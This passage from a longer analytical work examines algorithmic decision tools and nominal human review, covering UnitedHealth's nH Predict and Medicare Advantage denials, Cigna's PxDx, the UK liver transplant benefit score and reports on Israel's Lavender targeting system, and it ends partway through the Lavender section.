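The government expects to open a route for reviewing exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This would help people whose situation is so unusual that the formula obviously doesn't fit, such as someone whose illness is progressing very fast. It is less likely to help the many people in ordinary circumstances who fall just short of the next level because the formula slightly underrates one of their difficulties. A delegate with the power the Ombudsman proposed could consider both kinds of case.

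A small review team with sole power to change results would see cases from across the country and could treat them more consistently than individual assessors would. It could also notice when the same fault kept appearing and have the formula changed. However, an assessor who has visited an older person at home would have to persuade reviewers who have never met that person, and the older person may not have time to wait while this happens.

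The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the tool's results with the judgement of clinicians who have examined the same people, they could produce the first real estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

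## American health insurers: a doctor who decides under the pressure of a prediction

Australia's aged-care delegates sign results they cannot change. The doctors who review cases for UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest private insurers of older Americans, formally have more power. Only they may refuse care on medical grounds, and they are free to approve it. But patients and senators suspect that a computer's forecast often determines the decision before a doctor reviews the case.

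Medicare Advantage is the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare. The less care members use, the more money the insurer keeps. Stays in nursing facilities, where people recover from a stroke or a bad fall, are an obvious place to save. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), based on more than 280,000 pages of insurers' documents, puts the average cost of a stay in 2022 at about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

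An insurer can refuse to approve an admission, at a check called prior authorization, or approve it and later stop paying for the stay. Most published figures are about admissions, while the main complaint about UnitedHealth's software is about the decision to stop paying. Readers can easily mistake evidence about one decision for evidence about the other.

### From a forecast to a last day

The software is called nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several insurers and that UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, the company explains how the program fits into a stay:

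1. nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients. It estimates how many days they will spend in the facility, how much therapy they will have and where they will go next.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case.
3. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records, then either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor.
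4. The doctor, called a medical director, approves more days or ends coverage.

The company maintains that its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The main criterion is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide. A forecast based on other people's stays can't establish whether a particular patient meets that criterion.

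Even if this account is accurate, the forecast can still affect when someone loses coverage. A patient whose case is reviewed on day 17 can be sent home a week earlier than an identical patient reviewed on day 24, even if the doctor never saw the forecast. The subcommittee's report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, shortly before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare. The program projected a stay of 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. A single match between the projection and the refusal date proves little, since an accurate forecast would also produce one.

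Staff targets based on the algorithm's forecasts would be a stronger reason to worry. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Under that target, a stay forecast to last 16.6 days could differ from the forecast by only about four hours.

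The target may have applied to a coordinator's whole caseload, which would be less absurd but still harsh. Suppose a coordinator has ten patients with a forecast of 17 days each, or 170 days in all. The target allows 1.7 extra days in total. If one patient has a setback and needs 27 days, the other nine must leave after about 16.1 days on average for the coordinator to meet the target. A forecast describes typical patients, and some people will always need longer. When staff have to meet the forecast, a patient who recovers slowly uses up days that the coordinator needs for other patients.

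UnitedHealth has called the tool "a guide" and points out that coordinators may approve care but may not deny it. That is a real safeguard, but coordinators still decide which cases go to the doctors, who can deny care. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target can refer more patients to the doctors without breaking any rule.

### Refusals by year

The subcommittee obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. They show the share of admission requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused for three kinds of care after hospital:

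| Year | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation (intensive therapy) | Long-term acute care hospital | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |

The company refused nursing facility care about 3,000 times in 2019 and 34,000 times in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so nobody could have noticed the increase in nursing facility refusals from the public figures.

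The steepest rise came as naviHealth took over these requests, and 2022 was its first full year of handling them. But Humana, another large insurer, had used naviHealth since 2017, and its refusal rate for nursing facilities fell from 7.1% to 6.3% over the same period. CVS, the third insurer, refused 19.7% in 2022, well above UnitedHealthcare's rate. UnitedHealthcare's highest rates were for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, and an employee has declared to the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

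UnitedHealth's statements about admissions to nursing facilities are harder to reconcile. A company presentation from January 2022 described coordinators completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. The company told the subcommittee that this wording was a mistake if it implied that the program decided admissions. But in its 2026 filing, the company said coordinators had not used nH Predict in any part of their admission reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they had used it in some way before then.

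Other software may also have contributed. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. An internal committee recorded in its minutes that reviews were faster and refusals had increased, and it attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Some of the extra refusals may well have been correct. A few studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less care after hospital than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. The table shows that an insurer became much stricter while it automated its reviews, but not that nH Predict was the reason. It also omits stays that the insurer approved and then cut short.

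### The 90% error rate

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict. Their complaint popularized the claim that the program has a 90% error rate. They based this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If both figures are right, people appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so the share that were wrong overall could be anything from 0.18%, if the unchallenged denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

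Federal inspectors have since produced better figures for admissions. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) summarises their review of 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing facilities, patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals. The overall error rate then depends on the 820 refusals that nobody challenged:

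| Share of the 820 unchallenged refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 171 | 17% |
| 13% | 278 | 28% |
| 50% | 581 | 58% |
| 95% | 950 | 95% |

The figure in the second row comes from an earlier federal review, which avoided the problem by sampling refusals from 2019 whether or not anyone had appealed them. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and that the insurers should have approved them. The sample covered all kinds of care, and the inspectors thought wrongful refusals were especially likely for care after a hospital stay, so the rate for nursing facilities may be higher.

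As with the reviews of Australia's aged-care tool, people who appealed probably had stronger cases on average than those who did not, though illness also stops some people from appealing. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless, because the hospital may have sent a missing document later. Even so, 17% is a bad result, and it comes from the most favorable row of the table.

UnitedHealthcare did worse than average on this measure. A letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cites the inspectors' finding that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities. An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal people appeal can't have much confidence in its first decisions. The insurers inspected reversed a smaller share of appealed refusals for other care, 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36%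 for long-term hospitals, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

But the 99.7% is not an error rate for nH Predict. The company says coordinators had stopped using the program for admissions a year before the inspectors' data begins. To measure the program's accuracy, someone would have to compare its forecasts with the number of days patients turned out to need, including patients who never complained. The length of their actual stays wouldn't reliably show what they needed, because the insurer may have ended some stays to match the forecast.

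Appeal figures could become even less informative. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals people would appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But an insurer with such a tool could reconsider only the refusals likely to be appealed, which would lower its reversal rate without helping patients who were unlikely to appeal.

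### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off refusals of the mismatches in batches. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so on these figures their review was only nominal.

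Cigna answered that PxDx was not artificial intelligence, that it matched codes for relatively cheap tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment. The last point makes the harm smaller, since a surprise bill is usually less serious than losing a nursing bed, but it doesn't explain why a step that involved no medical judgement needed a doctor's signature. Patients sued in California, and a *Minute Order* (2026) issued for Judge Dale Drozd allows written arguments over whether they can sue as a group to continue until 24 February 2027.

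There is no comparable timing for naviHealth, but a rough calculation suggests that its doctors work at a much slower pace. UnitedHealthcare refused about 75,000 admissions across the three kinds of facility in 2022. If the 122 medical directors who worked for naviHealth in early 2026 had handled them all, each would have made about 600 refusals a year, or two or three per working day. Their real workload is heavier, because they also review ongoing stays and other insurers' patients. A naviHealth doctor may have time to read a file but see only the cases that a coordinator has picked out, on a date that the forecast helped to set.

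### What the Lokken case can decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit over nH Predict, because federal Medicare law overrides state-law claims about whether a patient deserved more care. He kept two claims, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to carry it out in good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and Tunheim allowed the patients to argue that a program had made them instead.

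The surviving claims are therefore about who decided, and UnitedHealth could have wrongly ended a patient's coverage without breaking the contract. UnitedHealth can point to a doctor's decision in each case. The patients will presumably have to persuade the court that a doctor who follows a program's forecast has not really made the decision. That would make the difference between real and nominal review a question of contract law.

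In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled what UnitedHealth must disclose. By then it had handed over about 5,500 documents and argued that the patients were on a "fishing expedition" for the rest. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), divided the material as follows:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement | The program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
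| Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Savings it expected on such care when it bought naviHealth | The overall value and profits of its businesses |
| Its internal AI board's reviews of nH Predict | Policies for facilities where it does not use nH Predict |

This suits a contract case. Pay and performance records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to coordinators who missed it. But without the program's data, the patients' experts can't readily test how accurate the forecasts were, so the case may end without anyone establishing nH Predict's error rate.

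The dispute is now about money. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get one. This argument would let the lawyers calculate losses for a whole group without examining each person's medical needs. The need for that kind of individual inquiry helped defeat the group claim in Michigan. A partial premium refund might be small compared with what a family spent on a nursing home after coverage ended, but the lawyers have also kept open a claim for other losses caused by the breach.

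In reply, UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. According to a *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the company to add this defence on 1 September, more than a year after the normal deadline. She did not decide whether it would succeed.

Georgetown Law's list of court papers, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on whether the patients may sue as a group or whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The patients' experts had until 14 October to submit their reports. Carol Clemens and William Hull were suing in their own names in February, but representatives of their estates had replaced them by September, according to the title page of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

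### Laws that require a clinician

Regulators and legislators have mostly responded by requiring a qualified human to make the decision. Medicare's rules for private plans, issued in April 2023 and in force from January 2024, allow an insurer to refuse care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. A doctor or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. In a February 2024 memo, the agency that runs Medicare added that insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

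The memo addresses the right problem but does little to help enforce its solution. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized the agency for not explaining how an insurer should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the person who assesses those circumstances. That same year, the agency declined to require insurers to report what software they had used in a decision and who had taken part, because it thought the reports would not be worth the effort.

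California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further in one respect. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse or delay care on medical grounds, and an insurer's software may not base its result solely on data about groups of patients. A forecast drawn only from similar patients would seem to fail that test. Several states passed related laws in 2025:

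- Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.
- Maryland, like California, requires software to take account of the patient's own history and circumstances.
- Nebraska forbids insurers to use artificial intelligence as the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds.
- Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal, "wholly or partly".

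The Texas wording is the strictest, because "partly" could cover a doctor who gives weight to a program's recommendation. It less clearly covers a program that only helps choose the date of a review. None of these laws would have helped the people in the Lokken case much, since federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. States also have little power to regulate health plans that large employers fund themselves.

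### WISeR brings the model to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 the federal government began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use artificial intelligence to help screen requests for selected treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not qualify.

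The companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share were 10%, a company reviewing a $10,000 procedure would earn $1,000, before any adjustment, for permanently refusing it and nothing for approving it. The clinician who signs the decision may earn a flat salary, but her company's income depends on refusals. The government wrote this incentive into the terms, and it is more direct than the reported target at naviHealth.

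The pilot has some protections. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary, or treat the patient first and face a review before payment. The quality adjustment could also make careless refusals unprofitable if it is large enough. But a fall in spending won't show whether the pilot is working, because wrong refusals save money too. To find out, the government would need to have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those where the doctor gave up and chose another treatment.

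### Does the signature change the decision?

All three insurers told the subcommittee that only human reviewers, not software, could issue a final refusal on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold under that policy. After Medicare's new rules took effect, the rate was 12.9% in June 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2022. One month's data can't rule out that the rules prevented a further rise, and the rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71% to 66%. But there is no sign that requiring clinicians to decide, which the insurers said they already did, made a large difference.

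This is to be expected if the targets and the time available stay the same. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds to review a case can't meaningfully disagree with the software. Half an hour is enough time to disagree, but automation bias makes that less likely if the forecast is in the file. CVS's reviewers could see its software's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to look. The Dutch benefits office at least hid its risk scores from the staff who checked the files.

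The doctor's signature is still useful because it identifies a person whom a patient's lawyer can question and whose licence a medical board can take away. But the doctor didn't set the target, choose the review date or buy the software. If the law holds only her responsible, she becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and protecting the managers who made those decisions.

Some changes would probably help more than requiring another signature. An insurer could stop measuring staff against the forecast and schedule reviews by the patient's condition instead of the predicted last day. The subcommittee's report recommended that Medicare collect refusal rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. This would have picked out UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility refusals by 2021. The inspectors' 2019 method of sampling refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, would also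 find mistakes affecting the four in five patients who never challenge a refusal.

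## Liver transplants in Britain: a formula that replaced the surgeon's choice

Doctors who review cases for American insurers are officially allowed to ignore a computer's forecast, but British transplant surgeons cannot override the ranking produced by the Transplant Benefit Score, the formula that orders patients on the national waiting list for many donated livers. If the formula puts a patient first, her surgeon can accept the liver for her or turn it down, but cannot give it to another patient on the same ward who seems to need it more.

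A liver that one patient doesn't get usually goes to another, who may also die without it, so refusing a patient saves no money. This makes the case for a fixed formula stronger than it was for home care in Australia, where the main argument was consistency.

### From donor zones to a national ranking

Until March 2018, each liver went first to the transplant centre for the donor's zone. The centre's doctors then chose among their own patients, mainly by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on which of the seven centres had listed them and who else was on its list.

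A working group began looking for a better system in 2013. The charity British Liver Trust describes three aims that the health service considered, each of which would pick a different person:

- Need: give the liver to the sickest patient, so that fewer people die waiting.
- Utility: give it to the patient likely to live longest afterwards.
- Benefit: give it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

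The group recommended benefit in 2014, and the National Liver Offering Scheme started on 20 March 2018. It belongs to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) gives the order of events when an adult donor dies:

1. Staff first offer the liver to priority groups, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed.
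2. If nobody there takes it, the computer makes a random draw. With a probability of 90% the liver goes to the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it goes to a smaller list of people with rarer problems, whom the computer ranks by waiting time.
3. On the main list, the computer keeps only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight. It scores each of them using 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, and also takes account of blood group.
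4. Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score. The centre has 45 minutes to answer, and if it declines, the next patient gets the offer.

The score is a rules-based algorithm whose weights statisticians fitted to past records.

The scheme covers fewer transplants than the publicity suggests. It applies to donors whom doctors declare dead because their brain has stopped working. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the local centre still gets the liver and its doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants up to September 2025. About 2,400 of those livers, a little over a third, went to patients on the main list.

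### What the five-year limit leaves out

The formula subtracts one prediction from another:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop after five years, or about 1,826 days. Researchers have run the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh through the model. An example is a man over 60 and a woman under 50, each with the median predictions for their age group.

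- His score: 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 days
- Her score: 1,573 − 861 = 712 days

He gets the offer. Now suppose that with the new liver he would live another 12 years and she would live another 30, while neither would survive five years without it. Over their whole lives, the gains would be:

- His gain: 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 years
- Her gain: 30 − 2.4 = 27.6 years

She would gain more than twice as much, but 25 of her extra years come after the period the formula covers, so her score would be the same even if the liver kept her alive to 90.

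The limit also undermines the scheme's aim, because it makes the formula mostly a measure of need when the planners had chosen to rank patients by benefit. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant comes out at roughly four and a half years for most people. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon someone is predicted to die without a transplant.

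The formula's measure of need depends heavily on age. The younger and older patients in Edinburgh were equally ill on the standard British index of liver disease, yet the model predicted that the older ones would die much sooner. This may be partly right, since an older body probably copes less well with the same disease. But waiting-list records are a poor guide to the effect of age, because patients leave the list when they get a liver and nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. If doctors used to operate quickly on the sickest young people, the records would make young patients in general look hardier than they are.

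Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116.

After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across ages. Someone who thinks everybody on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait could call that fair. But the transplant service had somewhat different aims. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives them as fewer deaths on the list and more years of life from donated livers, and a formula that counts survival only to year five can't measure the second.

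### A warning in 2015 and a complaint in 2023

A patient group pointed out this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", and added that a young adult can lose a career or a family because of a long wait. The developers later explained that they had data readily available for five years but not for longer. That is an understandable reason for starting with five years, but the group's objection deserved an answer, and the 2022 revision of the formula kept the limit.

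In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned by accident that a formula would decide her place in the queue for a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand it. No doctor could override her score, and she had nowhere to appeal. She later found a web app that calculates the score, built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how much her age counted against her.

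The Edinburgh results indicate that many younger patients would need very severe disease to have a good chance of an offer, while some older people could score high enough for an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. This is a milder claim than that of Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

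A BBC report, quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024), found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The transplant service replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. Both can be true, because patients can wait much longer without more of them dying.

Patients with cancer had a different complaint. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to The Lancet, showed that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for people with liver cancer than for otherwise identical people without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the formula.

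The statisticians had used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different records. None of the weights looked wrong by itself. The fault showed only when someone compared the results for the same imaginary patient with and without cancer.

Surgeons and liver specialists in Leeds and London defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This helps to explain why cancer patients as a group can wait longer, but not why a tumour should add to the life expectancy of someone whose other test results stay the same.

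The service had in fact corrected the cancer problem five months before the letter appeared. It has changed the scheme several times:

- In September 2019 an untested change slipped in with an update to the kidney scheme and altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed it after eight days.
- In 2021, statisticians who were updating the weights got "unexpected results", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* (2021). They traced these partly to the choice of baseline year and replaced it with a later period.
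- In October 2022 the service introduced new weights, which improved the position of cancer patients.
- In May 2023 it set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant.

The last change shows that doctors do still overrule the statistics, but in a committee and for everybody at once.

### Have fewer people died waiting?

The best argument for the formula would be that it saves lives. The ninety-month review follows adults who joined the list for a planned transplant:

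| Joined the list (year from 20 March) | Transplanted within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not reported |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
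| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months' patients only) |

The one-year results support the scheme. Among all patients in the review, the share who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year fell from 10.9% before 2018 to 8.6% afterwards, even though a smaller share received one. This is consistent with livers going to people closer to death.

The two-year figures are less impressive, falling from 12.9% to 11.1% overall, and the most recent patients have done no better than those of 2015/16. Some of the early gain may reflect deaths that the scheme postponed rather than prevented. The pandemic also disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and medical care changed in other ways over the decade.

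Even the early gain may not be due to the score, because the service introduced a national list at the same time. A national list ranked by the old severity index might have saved as many lives. Allen and colleagues compared ranking methods in a simulation before launch, and *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit produced fewer waiting-list deaths than the old allocation by centre. But a simulation depends on the same kind of survival predictions that critics dispute.

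One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly under the scheme, so there is no sign that it has wasted livers on people too frail to benefit from them.

Outsiders can test a published formula, which is another advantage it has over surgeons. Harrison's team could not have built an app that reproduced the private judgement of doctors in seven centres. If those doctors had favoured one age group before 2018, it would have been very hard for a patient like Meredith to prove it.

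People may also trust programs more than expected. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked members of the public to compare computer programs with healthcare staff. Participants thought staff were better at feeling and at thinking for themselves, and programs better at avoiding bias and mistakes. In three further studies, with 371, 181 and 378 people, participants came to prefer the program once they learned that it performed better than average or better than staff, especially at avoiding bias and mistakes. A separate survey in 2022 found support for using artificial intelligence to allocate livers, its organisers wrote on a BMJ blog.

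The support Rolison and colleagues found was conditional. The researchers told participants how well the program performed, information that Meredith's own doctors couldn't have given her.

### How scarcity magnifies a small difference

A ranking can produce very different outcomes for two groups even when their average scores are close. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations above group B's. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The highest scorers receive whatever is being allocated.

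| Share of everyone who receives it | Group A | Group B | A's chance divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 1.7 |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the supply changes. A bell curve thins out faster and faster far from the average, so a small advantage makes a bigger relative difference among the very highest scorers.

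Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a general rule. When the good is very scarce, the ratio between the groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

exp(t × ρ × Δ)

where t is the cut-off in standard deviations, Δ is the gap between the groups, and ρ measures how accurately the score ranks people, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Accuracy therefore widens the gap. If the score in the table's last row had an accuracy of only 0.5, the ratio would fall from 1.7 to 1.3, because luck would decide more of the places.

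This is not a good reason to prefer vague scores, because an accurate ranking helps the right people if group A really does need the good more. But if the score leaves out something important, as the liver score leaves out the years after year five, greater precision and greater scarcity both increase the effect of the omission. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares ratios with plain differences and shows that the choice of measure also matters. In the table, the difference shrinks from eight percentage points to about half a point while the ratio grows.

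The gap between age groups is much larger for livers than in this example, at more than one standard deviation in the Edinburgh scores. Livers are also extremely scarce, and each goes to only one of the suitable patients on the list. But a patient who misses one liver can compete for the next, so for many younger people the disadvantage means a longer wait rather than complete exclusion.

Before 2018, differences between centres probably gave some patients a chance they would not have had under a strict national ranking. Nobody planned that, and the same differences could just as easily have hurt them. Moon and Guha describe a more open alternative, in which each group receives a fixed share of the supply. The liver scheme already sends a tenth of the livers that reach its random draw to people with rarer conditions. The service could also reserve a share for younger adults.

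### Who answers to the patient?

Meredith's doctor could reasonably say that he hadn't chosen her place in the queue. The Liver Advisory Group, a committee of the transplant service, agreed the rules. A second committee approves them, and the service's medical director and senior managers make the final decisions about how liver transplants work. This is the problem of many hands again, but responsibility is easier to assign here because the service wrote its own formula and can't blame a supplier. The medical director seems the right person to answer for the five-year limit.

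As well as a defence of the policy, a waiting patient needs to know her own scores, which facts lowered them and whether those facts are correct. Her doctor can tell her this if the service supplies the figures. Judging by Harrison's app, supplying them would not be difficult.

Changing her place on the list is harder. If a surgeon could move her up, another patient would lose the liver without knowing about the dispute or having anyone to argue for them. Surgeons also naturally care most about their own patients. These are better reasons for refusing individual overrides than any government has offered for a benefits program. They don't rule out a national panel that weighs both patients' claims, but the present appeals panel decides only whether someone may join the list and doesn't raise their score.

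Doctors have one way to help a young patient whom the formula keeps passing over. They can give her a liver from a donor whose heart stopped, because the centre still chooses who gets those. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so she would take a greater medical risk because of a committee's choice about data.

The service began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to share it openly. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, who face longer waits under the scheme. In *NLOS*, PSC Support later welcomed the committee's recommendations for reducing that disadvantage. By December 2025 the committee had finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford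 to lead the changes. Rowe co-wrote the Lancet letter that exposed the cancer problem.

Putting a critic in charge is a promising way to answer for a formula, but it can only help people who are still waiting. The same limit applies to a recent change in how hearts are allocated. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, the NHS announced much higher priority for children when an adult's heart becomes available. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults. The change cannot make up for the death of any child who died waiting, whereas Australia could refund false debts years later.

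## Choosing military targets: brief human approval of machine-made lists

Armies also make mistakes that nobody can correct. In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli military had chosen many of its targets in Gaza from a list made by a computer program called Lavender, and that an officer approved each name after a brief review. The military denies that any program identifies militants.

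Yuval Abraham's report appeared in +972 Magazine (2024), which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and in its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostage. He identified the officers only by initials. Nearly every published figure about Lavender comes from these six people, and nobody outside the military has been able to check the figures.

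### What the officers described

By their account, a name passed through these steps:

1. Lavender learned what known militants had in common, such as patterns of phone use, and gave other people in Gaza a risk score for belonging to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that this and three other digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.
2. Commanders set the cut-off, and so the length of the list.
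3. An officer approved the name.
4. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when the person came home. Democracy Now! quotes Abraham as saying that whole families died in the strikes that followed.

The list grew to about 37,000 people within the first six weeks of the war, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 10% of them wrong, and approved the list for wide use. ThePrint reports that the officers knew of this error rate. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had picked someone. One officer, quoted in an extract published by Longreads (2024), normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

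The military disputes most of this:

| | The unnamed officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people as suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Who identifies a militant | In practice the program, whose output they treated "as if it were a human decision" | Analysts, for whom information systems are "merely tools" |
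| What happens before an attack | A check of about 20 seconds, in one officer's case | Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" |
| Strikes on homes | Deliberate and frequent | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as also saying that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) reports that the military flatly denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

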